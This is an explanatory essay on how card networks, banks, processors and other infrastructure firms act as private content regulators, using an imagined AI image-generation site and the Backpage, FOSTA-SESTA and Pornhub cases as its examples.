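# Payment processors and infrastructure providers as de facto content regulators for AI

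## How a card payment works and who can cut a business off

Card networks, banks, payment processors, cloud companies and app stores can all refuse to serve a business. When only a few firms sell something an online business needs, their refusal has much the same effect as a ban, even if the business has broken no law. Critics call these firms de facto regulators of online content because they write their own rules about what others may sell or publish, investigate breaches and punish them. The practice is older than generative AI. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the classified-advertising site Backpage in 2015 and the pornography site Pornhub in 2020, and payment firms have since put pressure on websites where people share AI models for making images.

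The easiest way to see who can cut a business off is to follow one payment. A small company might run a website that uses an AI model to turn customers' written descriptions into pictures. It charges each customer $10 a month, paid by credit card.

### Who handles the $10

A card payment has a bank at each end. The issuing bank gave the customer the card. The acquirer is the seller's bank, and it connects the seller to the card system. The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, writes the rules and routes messages between the two banks. Most small sellers never deal with an acquirer directly. They sign up online with a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which supplies the checkout page and usually relies on an acquirer.

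When a customer pays, the processor sends a request through the acquirer and the network to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it. The money returns by the same route, minus fees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Merchant Discount, Interchange, and Other Transaction Fees*, a briefing for the US Congress, the seller pays one charge, the merchant discount rate, and the other parties take their shares from it. For Visa and Mastercard credit cards in 2024, the average charge was 2.35% or 2.91%, depending on whose count is used, which is about 24 to 29 cents on $10. Both figures come from *Credit and Debit Card ‘Swipe’ Fees Totaled $236 Billion in 2024*, a release from the Merchants Payments Coalition, a retailers' lobby. The rate is probably higher for a small online payment, since processors often add a flat fee per transaction and banks charge more when no physical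 card is presented.

The issuing bank takes the largest share of the fees, called interchange. It can decline any payment, and if its customer later disputes one, it can take the money back through a chargeback. The seller's side normally bears the loss from a successful dispute.

The network's ordinary share is small, around 0.1% to 0.2% by the Congressional Research Service's (2021) estimate, or a cent or two here. The network bears none of the chargeback, but it writes the rules, fines acquirers that break them and can end a seller's access. Visa (2023) requires every acquirer's contract with a seller to include Visa's right to limit or terminate that contract. Yet the network and the seller may never talk. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, told GamingOnLinux that Mastercard had dealt with processors and their banks and never with Valve, although Valve had asked (*Mastercard release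 a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, 2025). American Express is an exception because it acts as network, issuer and acquirer at once.

The acquirer keeps a small markup and carries most of the risk. Mastercard (2026) makes it responsible to the network and the other banks for any rules its sellers break, including sellers that signed up through a processor. If a seller goes out of business with disputes outstanding, the acquirer has to cover them, so its contracts often let it hold back part of the seller's money as a reserve. It can refuse a seller or drop one later.

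The processor charges its own fee, which is the part of the total that the seller has most room to negotiate. It can also refuse a business, for similar reasons. Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* that processors' contracts give them much the same duties and liabilities as banks. They add that Stripe has obtained a special bank charter in Georgia so that it can join the card networks itself, which blurs the line between processor and acquirer.

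That leaves the seller with about $9.70, and the seller bears the first loss on any chargeback. It is also the only party that may not be selective, because Mastercard's rules require merchants to honour every valid card that a customer properly presents, without discrimination.

### High-risk sellers

Card networks place extra conditions on some legal businesses. Visa applies the label "High Integrity Risk" to legal businesses that, without proper controls, are more likely to put illegal sales through the network, and sorts them into three tiers. The top tier is online adult content, dating and escort services, gambling and pharmacies. The second is cryptocurrency sellers, file-storage sites and games of skill. The third includes tobacco, telemarketing and "negative option" subscriptions, in which customers keep paying unless they cancel. Mastercard has a similar list in its *Security Rules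 and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025).

Neither list has an entry for AI. The imaginary image site is an ordinary seller if it generates landscapes. If it sells sexual pictures, it is an adult-content seller, and Mastercard's adult-content standard on age and consent also applies. A free trial that rolls over into a paid plan might put the site in Visa's bottom tier whatever it generates. Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* extends the company's bans on nonconsensual sexual material and child sexual abuse material to computer-generated content.

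The acquirer does most of the work of registration. Before it takes on any high-risk seller, it must apply to Visa and pass a financial review. To serve the upper two tiers, it must also have its controls assessed, and it needs a separate approval for each trade in the top tier. It must then investigate each seller, register it with Visa and vouch for it again every year. Mastercard requires the seller's web addresses, the names of its owners and any earlier business relationships those owners had. An acquirer that skips Mastercard's registration risks a penalty of up to $10,000. If it ignores a notice, it risks $5,000 a month for up to three months and $25,000 a month after that.

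The price of staying in this market went up in 2026. Under Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025), an acquirer in the United States and several other regions pays $1,000 a year for each registered seller, $50,000 a year for a licence to serve such sellers, and 2 cents plus 0.1% on each payment. The payment fee on a $10 subscription is 3 cents, more than the network's ordinary share. An acquirer that declines the licence must drop all its registered sellers. The licence costs $5,000 per seller for a bank with ten of them and $50 per seller for a bank with a thousand, so the business will probably concentrate in a few specialist banks.

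Ordinary sellers face more checking as well. LegitScript, which sells merchant monitoring, reports in *Navigating Changes to Mastercard's Merchant Monitoring Program (MMP)* (2025) that from January 2026 a new merchant's website must be scanned before its first payment. The payments company Solidgate describes a further Mastercard rule, in force since July 2026, that gives acquirers 72 hours to investigate a seller when certain warning signs of a scam appear, and puts sellers with under six months' history under closer watch. Website scans suit shops with fixed catalogues better than image generators, whose pictures do not exist until a customer asks for them. A scanner can inspect only a generator's public gallery and marketing.

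### The list of terminated sellers

An acquirer that drops a seller for certain reasons must report it within five calendar days to a shared database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants, now "MATCH Pro"). Every other acquirer must search the database before signing a new seller. The entry includes the names, addresses and identity numbers of the owners as well as the business, so starting a new company does not get rid of it. The acquirer must also add a seller that leaves on its own if it believes one of those reasons applies when the seller gives notice.

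Mastercard gives acquirers eleven reason codes for adding a business to the list, including fraud, insolvency, illegal transactions and too many chargebacks. None covers bad publicity, but one covers violations of Mastercard's standards, which include the ban on "brand-damaging" sales in Rule 5.12.7. A business like the image site is more likely to be listed under that code than under the chargeback code, which applies only when disputes over three months exceed 1.5% of sales and total at least $5,000. At $10 per payment, reaching $5,000 takes 500 disputed payments.

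Entries stay on the list for five years. Mastercard removes an entry early if the acquirer says it listed the seller by mistake, or if the seller was listed for failing the card industry's data-security standard and has since met it. A listed seller may write to the acquirer, which must reply within 30 days, but no independent body reviews the case.

*Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, an article in the trade magazine The Green Sheet, reports that many acquirers reject any merchant listed in the MATCH database, whatever the reason for the listing, and that listed merchants who do find a bank pay much higher rates. Mastercard states that an acquirer may take on a listed seller, and in the same article the payments consultant Ken Musante calls the database a risk tool, not a blacklist. It seems fair to judge the system by how listed merchants are treated in practice.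 A seller that loses one acquirer could in principle go to another, but the database gives most of the others the same reason to refuse.

### What a doubtful customer costs the acquirer

If the image site has 500 subscribers, it takes in $60,000 a year. Even at the higher average rate, the total card charge on that is $1,746, most of which goes to the customers' banks. If we assume the acquirer keeps 1% of sales, it gets $600. Doubling that share would change little.

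Mastercard may charge the acquirer $200,000 for each seller involved in illegal or brand-damaging sales, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before it received notice. The full penalty equals 333 years of the $600 a year the acquirer earns from the site. If the acquirer thinks the yearly chance of the full penalty is more than 0.3%, keeping the site loses money on average, even before counting the cost of investigating it.

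Mastercard's penalty discounts also encourage acquirers to act quickly. Mastercard cuts the penalty by 25% if the offending activity stops within two business days of Mastercard finding it, and by 75% if the acquirer also employs an approved monitoring company and has followed the monitoring programme's rules. After two business days, there is no discount under this scheme. An acquirer that finds and stops the activity before Mastercard notices can avoid the penalty altogether.

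When Mastercard opens a case, the acquirer generally has five business days to send in a remediation plan, the seller's application and contract, its monthly sales, its monitoring reports and other documents. Cases that come from police or other government bodies allow only two. The acquirer therefore has to stop the activity before these documents are due. Mastercard may allow extra time for the documents if the acquirer has confirmed that the activity has ceased, so the surest way to get time to investigate is to stop the activity before knowing whether the seller broke the rules. An investigation that took a compliance officer ten hours at $60 an hour would also use up the year's $600.

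These rulebook figures overstate the usual cost. Mastercard can reduce a penalty because a seller's volume is small, and an acquirer can charge a risky seller more or try to recover a fine from it. Some banks specialise in such customers and presumably make money. But the balance of revenue and cost depends heavily on the seller's size. At the same 1%, a seller with $50 million in sales would be worth $500,000 a year to its bank, which would have good reason to pay for a proper inquiry. The small site's bank has almost no reason to do so, and checking an innocent small site costs as much as checking a guilty one.

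If Mastercard fines the acquirer, the acquirer may ask the network's Chief Franchise Officer to review the decision, but the seller has no such right under the rules.

### What else an AI service needs

The image site has to buy other services besides payments. The main suppliers are below, with rough descriptions of their markets.

| Need | Who supplies it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
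| Computing (graphics chips by the hour) | Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell well over half of all cloud capacity; dozens of smaller firms rent out chips | Move to a smaller firm, or buy chips |
| Web hosting | Hundreds of companies | Move, often within days |
| Network protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic | Cloudflare, Akamai and a handful of others | Move to one of a few rivals, or risk going offline |
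| Model hosting (storing and distributing AI models) | Hugging Face above all, with Civitai prominent for image models | Store the files elsewhere and lose the audience |
| App distribution | Apple and Google | Sell through a web browser; Android also allows other sources |
| Card payments | Visa and Mastercard, then American Express and Discover | Ask customers for bank transfers or cryptocurrency |

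A *chokepoint* is a service that few firms supply, that customers cannot readily replace, and whose supplier can identify a particular user and cut that user off. Many firms supply web hosting and customers can readily switch between them, so sites that lose a host often reappear. A cloud company knows who pays the bill but ordinarily does not see the images a customer's model generates, so it can exclude a known customer more easily than it can detect misuse. Only two companies run the main app stores, and they review the apps they carry, but a website is a tolerable substitute for many services.

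Card payments meet the conditions best. Four networks cover nearly all American credit cards, few customers will learn to use cryptocurrency for a $10 subscription, and the networks know exactly who the high-risk sellers are through registration. There are many more acquirers than networks, but because acquirers share the MATCH list, they can shut out a seller almost as thoroughly as a single firm could.

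An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. Someone who has already downloaded one and runs it on a home computer needs none of the suppliers in the table, so these chokepoints restrict people who sell a service much more than people who already have the files.

### What American law requires

Very little in American law obliges any of these firms to serve the image site. The First Amendment restrains governments. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that it did not bind a private corporation that ran public-access television channels, and a card network is further from government than that. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Court had recognised a private trader's freedom to choose its customers, subject to antitrust law. Phillips and colleagues similarly say that financial firms are neither state actors nor public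 utilities, and that their contracts give them very broad discretion to end a relationship, though not on grounds such as race or religion. A seller may not learn the reason. A bank that has filed a suspicious activity report with the government commits a crime if it tells the customer about the report.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. The law also protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. This protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. It applies only to information that somebody else provided, so a company whose own model generates an image has a weaker claim to protection than one that stores its users' uploads. The law does not require banks to serve a site, so people who object to a site and cannot sue it may well get further by writing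 to the firms that handle its money.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has begun to test the limits of payment companies' freedom to refuse customers. In a letter to Visa's chief executive that followed an executive order on debanking, the FTC (2026) called access to card payments essential for everyday commerce. It warned that a refusal that contradicts a company's own terms, or is otherwise unfair, may break the law. The letter creates no general duty to serve anyone. It mainly concerns customers whom firms reject for their political or religious views, so it would do little for a site that lost its processor over the pictures it sells.

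The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content only until the host learns of it, and requires the host to give users reasons when it removes their material or suspends them. EU payments law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account and licensed payment firms a right to fair access to banking, but gives online sellers no comparable right to accept card payments.

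## Backpage, the card networks and FOSTA-SESTA

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, set out to cut off the income of Backpage, a classified-ad website. The "adult" section, one of eleven ad categories, brought in about $9 million a month, and the company's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million. Dart's officers had answered more than 800 Backpage ads since 2009 and had made an arrest every time, for prostitution, child trafficking or a related crime. But Dart had little legal recourse against the site, because Section 230 protected websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts. He had already lost a case against Craigslist, a similar site. Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 anyway, under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and its advertisers moved to Backpage.

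So on 29 June Dart wrote to the chief executives and boards of Visa and Mastercard, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on sites like Backpage. Within two days both networks had cut the site off.

### How the networks left

In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), the lawsuit that followed, federal judge John Tharp of the Northern District of Illinois used internal emails to reconstruct those days. American Express had blocked its cards from the adult section in April, without hearing from Dart, because it feared for its reputation. Mastercard staff had been discussing Backpage since March, after complaints from shareholders, police and lawyers. On 10 June a Mastercard executive warned Bank Frick, a Liechtenstein bank that was one of Backpage's acquirers, that bad press could make the site "brand damaging", a phrase Mastercard's rulebook still uses.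 On 23 June the bank decided to drop Backpage from the end of July. Dart sent his letter six days later, and Mastercard's other acquirers soon dropped the site too.

Visa took slightly longer. Its American company told the sheriff's office that a separate firm, Visa Europe, held the relationship and that the American company could only "encourage an outcome". Dart's staff replied that Visa was the last holdout and that the sheriff would say so at a press conference on 1 July. Visa announced its withdrawal that morning.

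American Express had blocked only the adult ads. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments for the whole site, so people advertising rentals and jobs also lost card payment. Tharp found no evidence that either company had considered blocking only the adult ads. The sex workers' blog Tits and Sass pointed out that people used Backpage in over 80 countries, so a letter from one American county had changed what advertisers could buy abroad.

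The banks were less sure than the networks' statements suggested. Within days, two acquirers asked whether they could take Backpage back. On 2 July someone at Mastercard wrote that the network should "hide behind" the police referral, partly because it would be embarrassing if Backpage signed up with another acquirer.

### Why the letters were an unlawful threat

Backpage sued Dart for violating the First Amendment. Tharp denied an injunction. He accepted that one could read the letters as a threat, but thought the networks had left for their own business reasons. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed him on 30 November 2015.

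In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), Judge Richard Posner relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court had stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending warning letters to book distributors. A public official may denounce a business and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use threats of legal punishment to suppress lawful speech, even if someone else would have to carry out the threats. Dart had no power to prosecute Visa, but he could urge federal prosecutors to do so.

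Several facts persuaded Posner that Dart was threatening the networks. Dart had written to them as sheriff, on official stationery. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and the duty to report suspicious transactions, and he asked each company to name a contact within a week. A staff memo had recommended reminding the companies of "their own potential liability". His communications director then told Visa that the tone of the press conference would depend on whether Visa cut ties with Backpage. One Visa employee wrote to another that such messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Visa swore in an affidavit that it had never felt threatened, but Posner discounted this because he thought a Visa executive would be expected to say so.

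The letters also affected lawful speech. Nobody claimed that every ad on the site was illegal, and even the adult section included lawful ads for strip clubs and phone sex. Dart had asked the networks to stop payment for all of the ads.

Posner thought the two card networks gave in to a county sheriff because Backpage earned them so little. Their combined net revenue exceeded $22 billion. A network ordinarily keeps 0.2% of sales, so Backpage's entire revenue would have earned them about $270,000 a year. The real figure might have been higher because the site used foreign banks, but even ten times as much would have been trivial compared with the cost of a criminal investigation.

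Posner called the causal link between the letter and the withdrawal "obvious". That seems right about the timing and about Visa, but it is less convincing about Mastercard, because Bank Frick had already decided to leave. Posner argued that the companies had known for years what Backpage sold and had done nothing. He also worried that Tharp's approach would let officials coerce anyone by mixing threats with moral criticism, since targets would rather claim a change of heart than admit fear. This second argument is stronger, because a firm under pressure from an official will often have commercial reasons to give way too, and a court that demanded a pure motive would rarely find coercion. The Supreme Court applied the rule against such threats to a state regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

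The Seventh Circuit ordered Dart and his staff not to threaten payment companies with sanctions over Backpage, and to send Visa and Mastercard a copy of the order. It did not order the networks to resume service to Backpage. The networks were not defendants, and the First Amendment would not have bound them if they had been.

### Backpage without cards

Backpage apparently never regained open card service. It made its ads free, which kept the content that Dart objected to online, and promoted bitcoin and credits that customers could buy by post. GBH's *For Sex Industry, Bitcoin Steps In Where Credit Cards Fear To Tread* (2015), broadcast two weeks after the appeals ruling, described the same shift to bitcoin among sex workers. Dart's office had predicted that Backpage could not pay its lawyers and server bills for long without revenue.

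Backpage lasted almost three more years, partly by deceiving the card companies. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, admitted in a guilty plea that Backpage had disguised its charges to get around the card companies' refusal to process them, according to the Justice Department's *Backpage's Co-Founder and CEO, As Well As Several Backpage-Related Corporate Entities, Enter Guilty Pleas*. He later testified that Backpage began using shell companies when the card companies stopped doing business with it, according to the Cook County Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Dart Applauds Guilty Verdicts in Backpage Case* (2023). The money-laundering charges involved those shell companies.

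Federal agents seized the site on 6 April 2018 and arrested seven people on a 93-count indictment. Tharp dismissed the suit against Dart eight weeks later, the Associated Press (2018) reported, and the court ordered Backpage to pay $250,000 for "knowingly and repeatedly" making false statements in the case. In November 2023 a jury convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder, of money laundering, and two other executives of charges that included conspiracy to violate the Travel Act, an older law against using interstate commerce to facilitate prostitution. In 2024 the judge sentenced Lacey to five years in prison and the other two to ten years each. Posner's earlier statement that it was unclear whether Backpage was breaking the law now looks weak, but his rule did not depend on it, because officials who believe a site is criminal can prosecute it.

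### What FOSTA-SESTA changed

Congress had meanwhile passed the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), or FOSTA. The Senate approved it on 21 March 2018 and the president signed it on 11 April, five days after the seizure. People often call it FOSTA-SESTA because it includes parts of a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act.

The law made it a federal crime, under Section 2421A of the criminal code, to own, manage or operate an online platform "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, rising to 25 if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. In American law, trafficking means commercial sex that involves a minor, or an adult subjected to force,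 fraud or coercion. The basic offence also covers consensual prostitution.

The law also let anyone injured by the aggravated form of the crime sue for damages and legal fees. It allowed state attorneys general to bring civil suits under the existing trafficking statute, and defined "participation in a venture" under that statute as knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking.

FOSTA's exception to Section 230 is narrower than many accounts suggest. Section 230 never barred federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could charge Backpage's owners without the new act. The exception lets trafficking victims sue a platform under the older civil statute if the platform's own conduct amounts to criminal trafficking, and lets states prosecute a platform for conduct that would break the federal trafficking law or Section 2421A. It also covers conduct before 2018. It does not list the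 new damages claim under Section 2421A, so a platform facing such a claim could still argue that Section 230 protects it.

### What platforms took down

Two days after the Senate vote, before the law took effect, Craigslist deleted all its personal ads, including the non-sexual ones, citing FOSTA. It later also removed its "therapeutic services" section. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist who had advertised there, said he lost income and many clients.

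Koszyk joined a constitutional challenge led by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which defends the rights of sex workers. Judge Patricia Millett's (2023) summary of the other plaintiffs' complaints in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* shows that the caution spread beyond the business Congress had described, selling ads to traffickers. Woodhull censored its own publications. Alex Andrews, another plaintiff, sat on the board of a group that abandoned a tool for sex workers to report violent clients. The Internet Archive feared prosecution for preserving old web pages.

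Craigslist's decision probably had more than one cause. It had been in dispute with state officials over sex ads for a decade. It also knew from closing its adult section in 2010 that such ads move to other parts of a site, so deleting one category would have meant checking all the others.

### How often prosecutors and victims used the law

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report on restitution and damages under the new crime. The GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found very little to report. Federal prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran commercial-sex platforms from 2014 through 2020, but charged the aggravated offence in only one, against CityXGuide's owner, Wilhan Martono, in June 2020. Bethencourt, in *Backpage 'Successor' Laundered $21 Million Through Gift Cards and Bitcoin*, reports that Martono had registered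 at least seven web domains the day after the Backpage seizure. Prosecutors had charged the basic offence in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count.

By March 2021 no court had ordered restitution under the new section. One person had sued for $26 million in damages, and a judge had dismissed the case. Justice Department officials told GAO auditors that the law was new, did not apply to conduct before April 2018, and that older racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked well. Gretta Goodwin, who directed the GAO's work, told the magazine Filter that it might be too early after three years to say the law was of little use, though she agreed that it had not produced a wave of prosecutions.

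The GAO also found that enforcement had become harder. Many platforms moved their servers and domain names overseas, and advertisers spread across many sites and social media. Some platforms accepted gift cards and cryptocurrency, or hid payments behind third parties. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators dropped significantly after Backpage closed. Agents had known the site well, and it had generally answered legal requests for information. Critics of FOSTA often cite this drop, but the seizure and the law came five days apart, and the GAO said it could not tell which had caused the changes in the market.

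### Victims and workers

The sponsors' case began with trafficking survivors who had tried to sue. Congress had given them a right to damages in 2003, but when they sued sites that had carried ads for them, courts dismissed the claims under Section 230. Congress declared that it had never meant to protect such sites, and that they had been "reckless" in allowing the sale of victims. The evidence about Backpage supports much of this. Its filters blocked certain words, but advertisers made the same offers with symbols and photographs, and in Dart's case it produced no evidence that the adult ads were lawful. Backpage earned most of its income from those ads and almost certainly knew what it was selling.

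Opponents of the bill seldom defended Backpage. On the day of the Senate vote, the i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called the bill "well-intentioned but flawed" in a statement because it weakened Section 230. Sex workers had a more immediate objection, since they used the sites to find clients away from the street and to screen them in advance, and they expected to lose both. The New Republic read the GAO report as support for their warnings because it showed advertising moving to the margins.

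There is little direct evidence about safety. The best-known survey is Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's *Erased* (2020), written with the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling. Of 98 people who answered online, about 72% reported greater economic instability after the law and the seizure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers also questioned 38 street-based workers, but neither group was a random sample. The organisers opposed the law and recruited through networks of sex workers, which would tend to miss people whom traffickers controlled. Respondents also compared the present with an earlier period from memory. I would put more weight on the loss of income than on the precise share reporting violence, because losing the main place to advertise reduces income almost directly.

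### The courts narrow the law

Much of the fear came from the words "promote or facilitate". In 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that "facilitate" in its ordinary sense might cover anything that made illegal sex work easier, but that the crime might instead be limited to aiding and abetting. The court let the Woodhull challenge proceed because Andrews, who ran a website where sex workers shared information about clients and payment processors, arguably risked prosecution on either reading.

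Three years later the same court upheld the law by reading it more narrowly. Millett held, as the government had argued, that in a criminal statute the words mean aiding and abetting, so an operator must intend to help with the prostitution of a particular person. The crime does not cover general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers or the preservation of old web pages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, welcomed the narrowing but argued that it left online intermediaries uncertain about their legal position. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the ruling, and Congress has not amended the text.

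Civil suits against platforms followed a similar pattern. Courts at first disagreed about whether a victim had to prove that a site knew of the trafficking or only that it should have known. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the technology industry, required actual knowledge. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed to a run of later decisions in defendants' favour.

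In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit allowed a girl whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage to sue Salesforce, which had sold Backpage software for managing its customers. She had to allege only that Salesforce should have known what kind of business it was helping to grow, not that it knew about her. Section 230 did not apply because she was not suing Salesforce as the publisher of the ads. Plaintiffs have also brought trafficking claims against Visa over Pornhub.

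### Why firms remove more than the law forbids

FOSTA's new crime required intent, so a platform that merely hosted an ad it knew nothing about did not commit it. Defenders of the law could reasonably say that Craigslist overreacted, but a platform's lawyers have to consider the risk of an accusation as well as a conviction. Suppose a small forum earns $20,000 a year and would have to spend $500,000 to defend a single case, even if it won. Closing the forum makes financial sense once the yearly chance of a case passes 4%. The forum's value to its users does not enter the calculation, because they do not pay for it. Craigslist charged nothing for personal ads, so deleting them lost it no direct revenue.

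Vague wording makes lawful material seem riskier to host. If the law had plainly covered only aiding and abetting, an operator could have treated safety advice and massage ads as low risks. Because the law left "facilitate" undefined, an operator could eliminate the risk only by removing everything related to the subject. The card networks had done something similar in 2015, with even less at stake, when they cut off all eleven categories of ads to get rid of one.

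A later court ruling does not quickly undo these deletions. *Woodhull* came five years after them, and although it made convictions less likely, it did not make defending a case cheap. That cost may now be rising. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company that loses an early Section 230 motion cannot appeal immediately. The case was not about FOSTA, but Sophia Cope (2026), writing for EFF, argues that platforms will have to pay for long litigation even over claims that Section 230 should have ended at the start.

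## Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard

Backpage lost its card payments after a sheriff wrote to the card networks, but Pornhub lost them in December 2020 after a newspaper column, so there was no official whose threats a court could forbid. Pornhub is the best known of more than 100 pornography sites owned by a Montreal company that was then called MindGeek. A private equity firm bought it in 2023 and renamed it Aylo.

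Most videos on Pornhub were free to watch, and the company earned money from advertising and paid subscriptions. Until the end of 2020, anyone could open a free account and upload a video without proving their identity. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), written by the head of the FTC, describes such users, not professional studios, as the main source of material before 2020. *He used Pornhub as the gun* (Kenner, 2026), an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that people uploaded more than 6.8 million videos in 2019, far more than the company's moderators could handle.

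### Ten days in December

Nicholas Kristof's column "The Children of Pornhub" appeared in the New York Times on 4 December 2020. Much of it concerned Serena Fleites, whose boyfriend had filmed a sexual video of her when she was 13 and posted it on the site. Kristof also named the card companies that Pornhub relied on. Campaigners against trafficking had already written to Visa, and PayPal had dropped Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in 2019. After the column, Visa and Mastercard began reviewing their ties to MindGeek.

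On 8 December Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users. Two days later Mastercard said it had found unlawful content on the site and told the banks that connected Pornhub to its network to end card acceptance. Visa suspended payments while it investigated. On 14 December Pornhub took down all videos from unverified users, about 80% of its library.

The networks' existing bans on child abuse material and nonconsensual videos did not require sites to delete videos from uploaders they could not identify, and Mastercard wrote detailed requirements for identifying uploaders only in 2021. Pornhub chose the method itself, and it was crude because it sorted videos by who had posted them rather than by what they showed. Kenner, citing a complaint by the FTC and the state of Utah, reports that the company removed more than 347,000 videos as nonconsensual in 2020. That equals about 5%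 of the uploads from 2019 alone. The company surely missed some nonconsensual videos, but most of the videos in the purge probably showed consenting adults.

Card payments did not return to Pornhub after the purge. In August 2022 Alfred Kelly, then Visa's chief executive, wrote in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* that Visa had not restored payments on any MindGeek site with user-generated content. It did accept cards at the company's studio sites, which feature professional actors. Visa had restored payments on some of those sites within weeks, according to the investor Bill Ackman, who backed a lawsuit against the network. The cut was narrower than the one at Backpage, where the networks stopped payments for every category of ad.

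Performers with verified accounts on Pornhub lost their card-paying customers even though they had done what the site asked and their videos stayed up. They had no contract with Visa or Mastercard, so they had no standing to complain to either. The networks also did not publish a list of steps Pornhub could take to regain card payments.

### The advertisers kept paying

For the next 20 months, advertisers could still use cards to buy space on Pornhub through TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm, which the networks had not cut off. This left a large gap in the ban, since free videos earn money from advertisements even if no viewer subscribes.

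Ackman went on television to object to the gap. Fortune quotes him as saying that officials in Canada and elsewhere had tried to shut such companies down, but "the ultimate regulator is actually Visa", which could shut them down the next day. He offered to help pay for lawsuits and said he had no financial stake in the outcome.

Kelly took nearly the opposite view, writing that Visa follows the law in each country and does not make moral judgments about legal purchases. Yet in the same statement he suspended TrafficJunky, citing a court ruling from days earlier that he said was wrong. Mastercard also suspended it.

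### The case against Visa

That ruling came in a lawsuit that Fleites and 33 anonymous plaintiffs filed in Los Angeles in June 2021 against MindGeek, Visa and others. According to American Banker, Fleites says the video had 400,000 views when she discovered it and that MindGeek took weeks to remove it after she complained. By then others had reposted copies, one of which drew 2.7 million views.

Her main claim against Visa rests on the federal trafficking statute, the same law that FOSTA opened to more suits against websites. It offers two ways to sue a company that never dealt with the victim:

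- **Beneficiary liability.** The company knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. Carelessness about the facts can be enough, but the company must have participated in the venture.
- **Conspiracy.** The company actually knew of the wrongdoing, agreed to join in and intended to help. Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, since conspirators seldom write one down.

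The court dismissed the beneficiary claim against Visa early on and barred Fleites from bringing it again, so the dispute has since been about conspiracy.

In *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L* (2022), decided on 29 July, Judge Cormac Carney dismissed some of the claims but kept Visa in the case. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Carney reasoned that Visa had kept MindGeek as a merchant despite allegedly knowing that it made money from child abuse videos, and that MindGeek's decision to keep making money from them depended on Visa's decision to keep it as a merchant. The Pointer's *Visa provided the tool used to complete a crime* (2022) quotes the most important step in his reasoning, that Visa's agreement "can be inferred from its decision to continue to recognize MindGeek as a merchant". Pornhub's purge gave some support to the claim that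 MindGeek's decision depended on Visa's, since a company that deletes four-fifths of its videos within days of losing card payments would presumably have done much the same if Visa had insisted earlier.

The ruling did not determine what Visa had done. *Visa Must Face Lawsuit from Sex Trafficking Survivor, Judge Rules*, a commentary by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, stresses that Fleites could now demand documents and testimony from Visa. The ruling was enough to end TrafficJunky's card payments within days, before Visa had presented any evidence.

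### Dismissed, then revived

Three years later, on 26 September 2025, a different judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed every claim against Visa. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains how his reasoning differed from Carney's. Hsu accepted that Fleites had plausibly alleged that Visa knew of serious misconduct on MindGeek's sites, but not that Visa had agreed to it. On the facts she alleged, Visa had continued to provide a routine service, without adapting it to help illegal videos or coordinating with MindGeek about them.

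In the meantime, the Supreme Court had held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the attackers' organisation used their services and the companies did too little to stop it. Hsu applied the same reasoning to Visa. He allowed Fleites to amend her complaint, which she did in December 2025.

In the new version, the plaintiffs accused Visa more specifically of having an arrangement with MindGeek that made illegal conduct on MindGeek's sites less visible. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, they alleged that Visa and its member banks had suggested changes to words and descriptions connected with illegal content, and had lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking. Michael Bowe, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said Visa excused MindGeek from its ordinary standards because the company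 brought in so many transactions.

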